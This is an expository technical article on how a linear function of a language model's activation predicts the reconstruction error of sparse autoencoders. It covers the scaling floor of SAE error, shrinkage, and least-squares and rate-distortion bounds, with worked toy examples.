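# Linearly predictable structure in the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

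## Sparse autoencoders, reconstruction error and linear prediction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each direction will represent something a person can recognise. The approximation always leaves an error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original state predicts about half of that error and most of the variation in its size.

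Training reduces the SAE's reconstruction error, and a linear function is one of the simplest predictors. Remaining error that is this easy to predict suggests that either the SAE systematically misses something, or its limit of a few directions per token makes the error predictable.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of d numbers, called the activation x, for each token. The dimension d is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and below 5,000 in the models that Engels and colleagues studied.

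Single coordinates of x rarely mean anything. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French. In this account, the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and only a few features are present on any one token.

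An SAE tries to undo the sum. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation x̂:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors (biases), and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Its activity is its value on a given token, and its direction is its column in D. The reconstruction is the sum of the latents' directions, each multiplied by its activity, plus b. The width of the dictionary, W, is the number of latents, and it is much larger than d. L0 is the average number of active (nonzero) latents per token. Many of the SAEs in this literature have a width of 16,000 or more and an L0 of around 60.

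The SAEs discussed here use one of two versions of σ, TopK or JumpReLU. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. Both kinds of SAE are trained to minimise the squared distance between x and x̂, and the JumpReLU loss adds a penalty proportional to the number of active latents. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

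The nonlinearity in the encoder helps it recover features that share dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly. Every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### The error and its size

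The error vector is the activation minus its reconstruction, e = x − x̂. Like x, it has d coordinates and differs from token to token. To compare SAEs one needs a single number, and the usual one is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activation:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation, and the formula assumes the error averages to zero, which the bias b can ensure. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than outputting x̄ for every input.

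FVU weights each direction by its variance, so one direction with very large variance can dominate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explain 99.96% of the overall variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. A low FVU is therefore weaker evidence of good reconstruction than it appears, at least in models with such a direction.

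### Predicting the error with a linear map

Linear regression from a vector x to a number finds the weights a and constant a₀ that minimize the squared difference between a·x + a₀ and the target. Engels and colleagues use this form to predict the squared length of the error. Regression from a vector to a vector does the same for every coordinate of the target, so the weights form a d × d matrix B, and the prediction of e is Bx plus a constant vector.

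R² measures the quality of the prediction as one minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the target from its mean. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. (FVU is one minus the R² of the reconstruction as a prediction of the activation.) For the error vector, Engels and colleagues compute an R² for each coordinate and average them, so every coordinate counts equally regardless of its variance.

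In a toy case with d = 2, one feature adds 4 to the first coordinate and another adds 2 to the second. Each is present on half of all tokens, independently of the other, so the four possible activations are equally common. The SAE has a latent for each feature but can use only one per token (TopK with k = 1), so when both features are present it keeps the stronger and drops the other. Its decoder bias adds 0.5 to the second coordinate to make up for the average loss.

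| Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | Error e | Best linear prediction of e | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, −1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) |
| (4, 2) | (4, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

The activations have a total variance of 5 (4 in the first coordinate, 1 in the second) and the mean squared error is 0.75, so the FVU is 0.15. Only the second coordinate of the error varies, and its best linear prediction is x₁/4 + x₂/2 − 1. This leaves a mean squared residual of 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds. The prediction does well because the error is large when both coordinates are large, but it is not perfect because a linear function cannot represent that condition exactly.

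A linear map predicts most of this SAE's error even though its dictionary contains both features. If the second latent were missing, the error would be the second coordinate minus its mean, and R² would be 1. If a coin toss independent of x determined the error, the best linear map would always predict zero, and R² would be 0.

The squared length of the error works the same way. It is 0.25 on the first three rows and 2.25 on the last, the best linear prediction is x₁/4 + x₂/2 − 0.25, and R² is again two thirds. (For the activation (0, 0) the formula gives −0.25, which no squared length can be. Nothing in a linear regression prevents that.)

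In the toy case, the four rows are the whole population. A real regression uses a sample, and with enough weights it can fit chance patterns in that sample. For example, a regression for the second coordinate of the error, fitted to only the last three rows, gives x₁/2 + x₂ − 2.5, which matches all three exactly (R² = 1). For the first row, which was left out, it predicts −2.5 when the true value is −0.5, which is much worse than guessing zero.

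Regressing pure noise on d unrelated inputs over n tokens gives an R² of roughly d/n on the tokens used for the fit. With 5,000 inputs and 10,000 tokens, that would be about one half, as large as the headline result. Engels and colleagues avoid this by fitting on 150,000 tokens and measuring R² on 97,000 others. An accidental fit doesn't raise R² on held-out tokens, and a bad fit can make it negative.

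### Why the error drew attention

The interest in the error goes back to a curve from June 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs at OpenAI on activations from GPT-2 small and from models of the GPT-4 family, with up to 16 million latents, and measured how the error falls as the dictionary widens. Their normalised error is the FVU under another name. A pure power law, in which the error shrinks in proportion to W raised to some negative exponent, would go to zero in the end. Their data fitted substantially better with a constant added:

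FVU ≈ A·W^(−α) + B

A, α and B all depend on k, the number of active latents. For GPT-4 with k = 32, the published constants give α ≈ 0.16 and B ≈ 0.20. The fitted FVU is 0.42 at 131,072 latents and 0.30 at 16.8 million, and it stays above B at any width. Halving the gap between FVU and B takes about seventy times as many latents. Raising k to 256 lowers B only to about 0.17. The formula holds only for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

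The language model predicts text much less well without the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation with the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on an older metric, which compares the damage with that of setting the activation to zero.

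The constant was surprising because a wide enough SAE can in principle reconstruct any activation. Even with k = 1, its latents could be so dense that every possible activation has one pointing in almost the same direction. The constant is extrapolated from trained SAEs and is not a proven lower limit on the error.

In an appendix to the 2025 conference version, Gao and colleagues guessed that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured might be plain Gaussian noise. They trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian data with 768 dimensions and found an exponent of −0.04, against roughly −0.26 for GPT-2 small. At those rates, doubling the width removes about 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. A component that shrinks so slowly would look much like a constant over any range of widths that is practical to train. Engels and colleagues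 took up the guess, rewording it as "components with denser structure than simple SAE features".

As of 2024, the evidence for the floor came from one layer of one family of models. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, have since refitted the law layer by layer on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. Most layers have SAEs of too few widths to tell a floor from a shallow slope. At the six layers where they could estimate a floor, it was higher where the activations lie on a more curved surface with more dimensions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model another way that width can be wasted. A feature that varies continuously over several dimensions can take up many latents, so that the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. They leave open whether this happens in real SAEs.

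The name "dark matter" also dates from 2024 and has had two meanings. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), used it for features too rare for any SAE to find. An SAE with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model itself, Claude, could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features had yet to be found. Engels and colleagues use the name for the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, whatever its source. The two meanings coincide only if rare features make up the whole error, and whether they do is disputed.

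Fitting a linear map takes little compute, so it is a practical first step in the dispute. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, no linear map could predict it, and R² on held-out tokens would be near zero. But a linear map can partly predict noise that is part of the activation x. Suppose signal and noise have equal variance along some direction, and the SAE keeps the signal and drops the noise. The best linear prediction of the noise is then half of the activation along that direction, with an R² of one half.

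## Predicting the error vector from the activation

Fitting a linear map from activations to errors requires many activation-error pairs. Engels and colleagues got theirs from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each in the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They ran the passages through three models and put the activations through SAEs that others had trained. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 2,304 and 3,584 coordinates. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, they used Llama Scope, a public set of TopK SAEs with k = 50 and two widths per layer.

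They dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, so position would otherwise affect the results. The remaining 824 tokens from each of the 300 passages make about 247,000 activations. The cut also removes the special token that marks the start of a text, where some models have extremely large activation values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Gemma 2 2B, a single direction accounts for 77% of the activation variance when all tokens are included and 15% when special tokens are excluded.

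Engels and colleagues randomly chose 150,000 activations for the fit and kept the other 97,000 for measuring R². Because they split the data by token, the same passages appear in both sets. With only 300 passages and thousands of weights per coordinate, the map could fit quirks of individual passages, which would raise R² on the held-out tokens too. Splitting by passage would be a stricter test.

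### The best linear map

The regression looks for the d × d matrix b and the constant vector v that minimise

mean of ‖e − (bx + v)‖²

Engels and colleagues write b* for the best matrix. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions on what the prediction leaves over: it must average zero, and it must be uncorrelated with every coordinate of x. The solution is

b* = Cov(e, x) · Cov(x)⁻¹

v = ē − b*x̄

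Here ē and x̄ are the mean error and activation. Cov(x) is the d × d covariance matrix of the activation, and Cov(e, x) contains the covariance of each error coordinate with each activation coordinate. Multiplying by the inverse of Cov(x) corrects for correlations between the activation's coordinates, so that the map does not count the same variation twice.

In the toy case above, where the SAE could use only one of its two latents per token, the two coordinates of the activation are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 1. The second coordinate of the error has a covariance of 1 with the first coordinate of the activation and 0.5 with the second. Because the activation's coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is the covariance divided by the matching variance, which gives 1/4 and 1/2. The average activation is (2, 1), and the decoder bias of 0.5 makes the error average zero, so the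 constant is 0 − (2/4 + 1/2) = −1. The predicted second coordinate of the error is therefore x₁/4 + x₂/2 − 1, as before.

The map splits the error vector in two:

linear error = b*x + v

nonlinear error = e − (b*x + v)

The nonlinear error is uncorrelated with the activation, so it is also uncorrelated with the linear error, and their variances add up to the variance of the whole error. In the toy case, the two variances are 0.5 and 0.25, and the total is 0.75.

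Since e = x − x̂, the formula for b* has a second form:

b* = I − Cov(x̂, x) · Cov(x)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The activation is trivially a linear function of itself, so the only thing left to predict is the reconstruction. The nonlinear error is therefore the part of the SAE's output that no linear function of the activation can reproduce, with its sign reversed. An autoencoder that was linear throughout would have an R² of 1 however badly it reconstructed. A high R² says how the SAE fails, and one needs the FVU to know how much.

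### Averaging R² over coordinates

The R² that Engels and colleagues report is a plain average over the coordinates of the error. The alternative is to weight each coordinate by the variance of its error, which gives the share of the total error variance that the map predicts. The two can be far apart. Suppose two SAEs each leave an error with a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second:

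| | Error variance | R², SAE A | R², SAE B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plain average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average weighted by variance | | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The plain average is one half for both, although the map predicts about a quarter of A's error and three quarters of B's.

The plain average also depends on the choice of axes. If the two coordinates of A's error are uncorrelated, and so are their predictions, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each new coordinate an R² of 0.26. The plain average then falls from 0.5 to 0.26, although the errors are the same. The weighted average doesn't change under rotation, which is an advantage because single coordinates of an activation rarely mean anything.

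When one direction dominates, weighting can hide worse reconstruction in the other directions. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the FVU of four Gemma Scope SAEs is 1.56 times as high outside the activation's largest direction as it is overall.

### How much of the error the map predicts

Engels and colleagues found R² values between 15% and 72% across Gemma Scope SAEs at six layers of the two Gemma models, with lower values for SAEs that have more latents or a higher L0. The first version of the paper gives a range of 30% to 72% for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so the lowest values seem to come from other layers. The abstract roughly summarizes the full range as "about half of the error vector".

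The curves that they fitted to the FVU allow a rough check on it. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues give the FVU of the SAE alone as

FVU ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

Adding the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction lowers the FVU to about 0.122. An SAE with 131,072 latents has a fitted FVU of 0.251, so the prediction accounts for 51% of the variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. This ratio gives more weight to coordinates that the SAE reconstructs badly, so the figure of "about half" does not seem to be an artefact of the plain average. At 16,384 latents, the same calculation gives 61%. Engels and colleagues describe the linear and nonlinear errors as approximately equal for an SAE of that size and L0, so the curves and the direct measurement agree only loosely.

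O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, repeated the regression at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared Gemma Scope with SAEs they trained only on about 50 million tokens of medical text, mostly exam questions. The map predicted less of the medical SAEs' error than of Gemma Scope's. They conclude that the medical SAEs had learned linear structure that Gemma Scope leaves in its error. L0 confounds the comparison, because they let it rise with width in their own SAEs, from 20 to about 650, and within Gemma Scope a higher L0 goes with a lower R². But the language model was the same throughout, so the predictable share can't be a property of the model's activations alone.

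Engels and colleagues take their result to mean that "there are large linear subspaces that the SAE is mostly failing to learn". A linear subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build from a few chosen directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. If an SAE ignored one subspace and reproduced everything else, the error would be the part of the activation in that subspace. Multiplying the activation by the matrix b* would give exactly this error, so R² would be 1.

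The reverse inference is weaker, because R² is also high (two thirds) for the toy SAE, which has a latent for every feature. An average R² does not distinguish a few directions that the SAE ignores from many that it reconstructs poorly. The singular values of b*, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along different directions, could separate the two cases. An ignored subspace gives values near 1 for its own directions and near 0 for the rest, while the toy SAE gives 0.56 and 0.

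### Shrinkage

The error could also be predictable simply because the reconstructions are too short. Early SAEs were trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activities. Making every activity slightly too small reduced the penalty but also shortened the reconstructions, an effect called shrinkage. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs limit how many latents are active and don't penalize the size of their activities, so they should be less prone to shrinkage. Even so, Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions have a norm about 10% smaller than that of the activations. Perhaps b* only corrects for this difference.

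If shrinkage were the whole story, the reconstruction would be x̂ = sx for some s below 1. Then

e = (1 − s)x

b* = (1 − s)I

If the error were a fixed positive multiple of the activation, the linear prediction would be exact, with an R² of 1, and the cosine between the linear error and the activation would also be 1. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of around 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. At that angle, only a quarter of the linear error's squared length lies along the activation, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

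The error is also too large for shrinkage alone to explain. A reconstruction that was 10% too short but otherwise accurate would leave 1% of the activation's variance unexplained, whereas the SAE with 131,072 latents leaves 25%.

The cosine test has a gap because it assumes that the SAE shrinks every direction equally. Suppose it shrinks only some directions, which together hold a quarter of the activation's variance. The cosine, computed from averages over all tokens, would then be 0.5 whether the reconstruction lost 10% of the activation along those directions or all of it. The size of the error again helps distinguish these cases. The linear error of the SAE with 131,072 latents has about 13% of the activation's variance (0.251 minus 0.122), so the reconstruction would have to lose about 72% of the activation along the affected directions. A loss that large is hard to distinguish from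 failing to learn a subspace.

O'Neill and colleagues measured shrinkage in another way and found very little, both in Gemma Scope and in their own SAEs. They computed the factor γ that minimises

mean of ‖x̂/γ − x‖²

A γ below 1 means scaling the reconstruction up would bring it closer to the activation. All the reported values of γ were close to 1, which seems at first to conflict with the reconstruction's norm being 10% smaller than the activation's.

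The two findings are compatible. γ equals 1 exactly when the error is, on average, perpendicular to the reconstruction. The activation, reconstruction and error then form, on average, a right triangle with the activation as the hypotenuse. The reconstruction is shorter because part of the activation is missing from it. If the reconstruction is 10% shorter, the error has 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the activation's squared length. Stretching the reconstruction to the activation's length would increase the error. On this account, most of the shortfall in length is a consequence of the error and does not explain where the error comes from.

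### What a predictable error can contain

A positive R² on held-out tokens rules out an error that is uncorrelated with the activation. If the error were uncorrelated, the SAE would return the activation plus unrelated noise, and its reconstructions would vary more than the activations do. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are instead shorter than the activations, which suggests that the two are correlated. Ruling out an uncorrelated error shows little, however, because training to minimise squared error produces some correlation between error and activation anyway.

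It is still unclear what the linear error contains. A feature missing from the autoencoder adds its direction to the error whenever it is present in the activation, and b* can fully recover that contribution only if the direction does not overlap with the rest of the activation. Otherwise, part of the missing feature ends up in the nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues assume that no linear function of the activation can predict introduced error, meaning the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. They call this assumption reasonable because the SAE is a nonlinear function, but note that if it fails, they will overestimate the dense component, the part of the activation that is present on most tokens and is not a sum of a few sparse features. The assumption fails in the toy case, where all of the error is introduced error and a linear function of the activation predicts two thirds of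 it.

If the SAE does ignore a subspace, the reason may be its sparsity penalty rather than a dictionary that is too small. Under the JumpReLU loss, every active latent adds the same penalty, so using one lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that penalty. A component with little variance spread over several dimensions would take several latents and improve the reconstruction only slightly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggested that the linear half of the error might be of this kind. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues similarly propose that the language model needs a dense, low-dimensional component that a sparse code represents badly. A larger dictionary can supply missing features, but it would help much less with a component like that.

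## How predictable the error of any least-squares reconstruction must be

Because training minimises squared error, an SAE's error correlates with the activation even if no feature is missing. This section uses the definitions of the error and R² to calculate how strong that correlation must be, and cites equivalent results from lossy compression theory where they exist.

Rounding a number to one bit shows the effect. Suppose x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the code keeps only its sign. The reconstruction with the smallest squared error is the average of the positive or the negative half, 0.80 or −0.80, and its FVU is 0.363. *Scalar Lattices and Probabilistic Shaping for Dithered Wyner-Ziv Quantization* (Şener, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean squared error of 0.727 for a source with variance 2, which is the same fraction of the variance. For positive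 x the error is x − 0.80, so it is negative for small values and positive for large ones. The best linear prediction of the error is 0.363x, with an R² of 0.363, even though this example has no features for the code to miss.

Moving the two reconstruction points out to ±1.25 removes the correlation but raises the FVU to 0.571. *On Constrained Randomized Quantization* (2012) shows that, in general, a rule that always turns the same input into the same output cannot make its error independent of the input, but can make the two uncorrelated by shifting its reconstruction points. *The Quadratic Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function for Source Uncorrelated Distortions* (Derpich, Østergaard and Goodwin, 2008) proves that, for normally distributed data, an uncorrelated error always requires extra bits. At an FVU of 0.25, the paper's formula gives 1.16 bits per number, against 1 bit for the best code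 without that restriction. An SAE whose error had an R² of zero would not be a perfect feature finder, because simply scaling its output down would improve it.

### Why the error correlates with the activation

Fix the encoder, so that every token has a given list of activities z, and choose the decoder x̂ = Dz + b that minimises the squared error. The error then averages zero and is uncorrelated with every latent's activity. (If it did correlate with some latent, adjusting that latent's direction would reduce the error further.) The reconstruction is a linear function of z, so the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction too. Since x = x̂ + e,

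Cov(e, x) = Cov(e, x̂) + Cov(e, e) = Cov(e)

where Cov(e) is the covariance matrix of the error with itself. It is zero only if the error never varies, so any imperfect least-squares reconstruction has an error that correlates with the activation. *Source Coding Optimization for Distributed Average Consensus* (2017) states the version for single numbers, which holds for any rounding rule optimised for the distribution of its input.

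The toy SAE with two latents and k = 1 does not meet this condition, because its decoder uses the true feature directions. Refitting the decoder to the same activities changes the reconstruction of both (4, 0) and (4, 2) to (4, 1) and makes the other two reconstructions exact. The first latent's direction now contains a little of the second feature, which compensates for tokens where that feature is present but its latent is not selected. The FVU falls from 0.15 to 0.10. The second coordinate of the error has a variance of 0.5, equal to its covariance with the second coordinate of the activation, as the identity requires. R² falls from two thirds to one half.

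Real SAEs can also violate the condition. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latents' activities, changes which decoder is best. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives this decoder, which has the form of a ridge regression and so has smaller weights than least squares would give. The error and the reconstruction then correlate positively, which is another form of shrinkage. Training that stops too early can leave correlations of either sign.

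A change of data can do the same, because a decoder is optimal only for text like its training text. Dorrell tested different optimality conditions, on how latents may overlap, with an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated them on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. Engels and colleagues measured R² on the Pile, excluding the first 200 tokens of each passage, so the identity probably holds only approximately for their data.

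### The lower bound

A very crude linear prediction is enough to show that R² cannot be smaller than the FVU. Predict the error as the activation, minus its mean, multiplied by the FVU. Let Vₑ and Vₓ be the variances of the error and the activation, each summed over coordinates, so that FVU = Vₑ/Vₓ. The mean squared difference between the error and this prediction is

Vₑ − 2·FVU·Vₑ + FVU²·Vₓ = Vₑ(1 − FVU)

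The middle term on the left uses the identity Cov(e, x) = Cov(e), and the right-hand side follows because FVU·Vₓ = Vₑ. The crude prediction thus has an R² equal to the FVU, and the best linear map can only do better:

R² ≥ FVU

This R² weights each coordinate by its error variance. Engels and colleagues report the unweighted average over coordinates. By the same argument, each coordinate's R² is at least its FVU, so the unweighted average is at least the average of the coordinates' FVUs.

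Putting Cov(e) in place of Cov(e, x) in the formula for the best map gives the exact value:

b* = Cov(e) · Cov(x)⁻¹

R² = tr(Cov(e) · Cov(x)⁻¹ · Cov(e)) / tr(Cov(e))

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this formula gives the same lower bound on R², with equality exactly when Cov(e) is a multiple of Cov(x). In that case, the reconstruction loses the same share of the variance in every direction.

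A single number has only one direction, so its R² always equals the FVU, as in the one-bit example. Arildsen and Larsen (2013) use this case in *Compressed Sensing with Linear Correlation Between Signal and Measurement Noise*. They write the output of a least-squares rounding rule as αx plus noise, where α is 1 − FVU and the noise is uncorrelated with x and has α(1 − α) times its variance. They apply this to recovering sparse signals from rounded measurements. With one bit per measurement, accounting for the correlation between x and the rounding error cut the reconstruction error by up to about 7 decibels, roughly a factor of five.

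The bound holds under weaker conditions than the exact formula. It requires only that the covariances between matching coordinates of the error and the reconstruction sum to zero, not that every covariance between them be zero. If the sum is positive, because the reconstructions are too short, the minimum predictable share is even higher. The bound can fail only if the reconstructions are too long. O'Neill and colleagues measured a scaling factor γ close to 1 for Gemma Scope, so the sum is close to zero, provided the error averages zero. The bound should therefore hold for these SAEs to a good approximation. For the SAE with 131,072 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the bound is 0.25, about half of the predictable share estimated from the fitted curves.

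### An example without features

R² can be far above the FVU even when the data have no sparse features. Take two independent, normally distributed coordinates with variances of 10 and 1. Suppose a code reconstructs the first well and ignores the second, leaving an error variance of 1 in each.

| | Variance | Error variance | FVU | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
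| Second coordinate | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 11 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The overall FVU weights the two coordinates by their variance, so it depends mostly on the first. R² weights them by their error variance, which is the same for both, so they count equally.

This is the best way to allocate a fixed number of bits for such data. The rule is known as reverse water-filling in rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits a description needs for a given error. Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* that the optimal code sets one level of error, the water level, for all coordinates. Coordinates with a variance above this level receive enough bits to bring their error down to it, while the rest receive none, so their whole variance becomes error. With a water level of 1, the first coordinate gets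 about 1.7 bits and the second gets none.

Şener and colleagues give the form of the ideal reconstruction for each coordinate x. If x has variance σ² and the error has variance D, the reconstruction is (1 − D/σ²)x plus independent noise. The error is therefore (D/σ²)x minus that noise, and D/σ² is both the coordinate's FVU and the R² of predicting its error linearly from x.

An optimal code for structureless Gaussian data can thus produce an R² of about one half. An SAE has a limit on active latents instead of bits, but it too gains little by using them for directions with little variance. One can reasonably infer from a similar R² that an SAE is failing to learn some subspace, since the code in the example leaves one out. But that subspace need not contain features, and leaving it out may be the right choice under the limit on latents.

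### More features than dimensions

Unlike the two coordinates in the Gaussian example, features in superposition overlap, so a linear map can recover a missing one only in part.

Consider three features in a plane, with directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and uncorrelated strengths of equal variance. The SAE has learned the first two perfectly and lacks the third, so the FVU is one third. The error is the third feature's strength times its direction, minus the average. Together, the three features give the activation the same variance in every direction of the plane, 1.5 times that of a single feature. The best linear map from activation to error therefore projects the activation onto the third direction and multiplies the result by 1/1.5, or two thirds.

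Apart from a constant, the map predicts 2/3 for a token with only the third feature present at strength 1. It predicts 1/3 for a token with only the second feature, which lies 60 degrees from the third, and −1/3 for a token with only the first, although the third feature is absent from both. A weak third feature and the overlap of the other two can produce the same prediction, and the map's R² is 2/3. One third of the error therefore counts as nonlinear, although the error consists entirely of a missing linear feature.

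The same calculation works for n features of equal variance whose directions spread evenly over d dimensions. Each direction then carries n/d times the variance of one feature, and if one feature is missing,

R² = d/n

With d = 3,584, as in Gemma 2 9B, and 131,072 features, this is 0.027. A linear map would therefore predict less than 3% of the error caused by one missing feature, and the rest would appear to have some other source. Real features differ greatly in variance, and a linear map would predict a larger share of the error caused by a high-variance one.

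Correlations between features also affect how much of a missing feature stays in the error. For example, a dictionary might contain "dog" but not "labrador", two features that occur together far more often than chance. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary then mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Only the part of the missing feature that the other latents' activities cannot predict stays in the error.

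### Many missing features at once

A single missing feature among many is hard to predict, but many missing features are easier to predict together. Suppose the activation is a sum of features with random directions, with far more features than dimensions, and the SAE lacks features that account for a share p of the variance. The missing features are numerous enough that their variance, like that of the whole activation, is spread almost evenly over all dimensions. Cov(e) is then close to p times Cov(x), which is the case in which R² equals the FVU. Both are about p, and the nonlinear FVU, the part that neither the reconstruction nor the linear map explains, is about p(1 − p).

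For n features of equal variance with a random spread of directions, a more careful approximation gives

R² ≈ p + (1 − p)·d/n

nonlinear FVU ≈ p(1 − p)(1 − d/n)

For 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, the values are:

| Share of variance missing (FVU) | R² | Nonlinear FVU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

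The nonlinear FVU is a parabola. It is zero when no feature is missing, because there is no error. It is also zero when every feature is missing, because the reconstruction is then constant, so the error is the activation itself and the linear map predicts it perfectly. The nonlinear error is largest in between, even though the SAE in this model makes no mistakes on the features it has and the activation contains no noise. Arildsen and Larsen's α(1 − α) is the same parabola, with α as the share that the reconstruction keeps.

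Engels and colleagues came across this parabola in a simulation reported in an appendix. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random Gaussian vectors in 4,000 dimensions, weighted by a power law, with about 100 present at a time. To imitate an SAE with missing features, they left some of the vectors out of the sum. They fitted the linear map and plotted how much variance the map and the imitation reconstruction explained together. They had hoped for a straight line, and got one with directions taken from a real SAE. The random vectors gave a parabola, with the least variance explained in the middle, even without added noise.

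Engels and colleagues were not entirely surprised by this, since random vectors had been a poor substitute for activations in other work, and they suggested that the simulation lacked the structure of real SAE latents. The formula p(1 − p) gives a more specific reason, which is that a linear map cannot separate the missing vectors from the rest when both fill the same space. The formula explains the general shape of the curve but not its exact values, because they plotted the number of missing vectors, which under a power law isn't proportional to the missing variance.

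The simulation has a large nonlinear error that consists entirely of missing features, whereas Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error of real SAEs is mostly introduced error. Their interpretation requires the missing features to lie in directions where the rest of the activation has only a small component.

### What an R² above the FVU shows

Gemma Scope's errors are more predictable than those of the random-vector model. At an FVU of 0.25, R² is 0.28 for the random-vector model and about 0.51 for Gemma Scope at layer 20, according to the fitted curves. R² equals the FVU only if the SAE loses the same share of variance in every direction, so an R² above the FVU shows that the error is concentrated in directions where the SAE captures little of the variance.

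If the error and the activation have the same principal axes (perpendicular directions along which each is uncorrelated), one can say how uneven the losses must be. Let fᵢ be the FVU along axis i. Averaging over the axes, weighted by the activation's variance along each, gives

FVU = average of fᵢ

R² = (average of fᵢ²) / (average of fᵢ) = FVU + (variance of fᵢ) / FVU

An R² of twice the FVU means that the standard deviation of the fᵢ equals their average, which can happen in very different ways. An SAE could completely miss directions that hold 10% of the activation's variance and have an FVU of about 0.17 in every other direction. Or it could perfectly reconstruct directions that hold half of the variance and lose half of the variance in each of the others. Both cases give an FVU of 0.25 and an R² of 0.50, but only in the first does the SAE fail to learn a subspace altogether.

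The cosine between the linear error and the activation provides a rough check on this reasoning. When the losses are even, the linear error is a fixed fraction of the activation and the cosine is 1. In general, the cosine is about the square root of FVU/R², which is 0.70 for the layer 20 values (0.25 and 0.51). Engels and colleagues measured around 0.5. Part of the difference may come from the average activation, which the calculation subtracts. Leaving it in makes the activation longer, which lowers the cosine.

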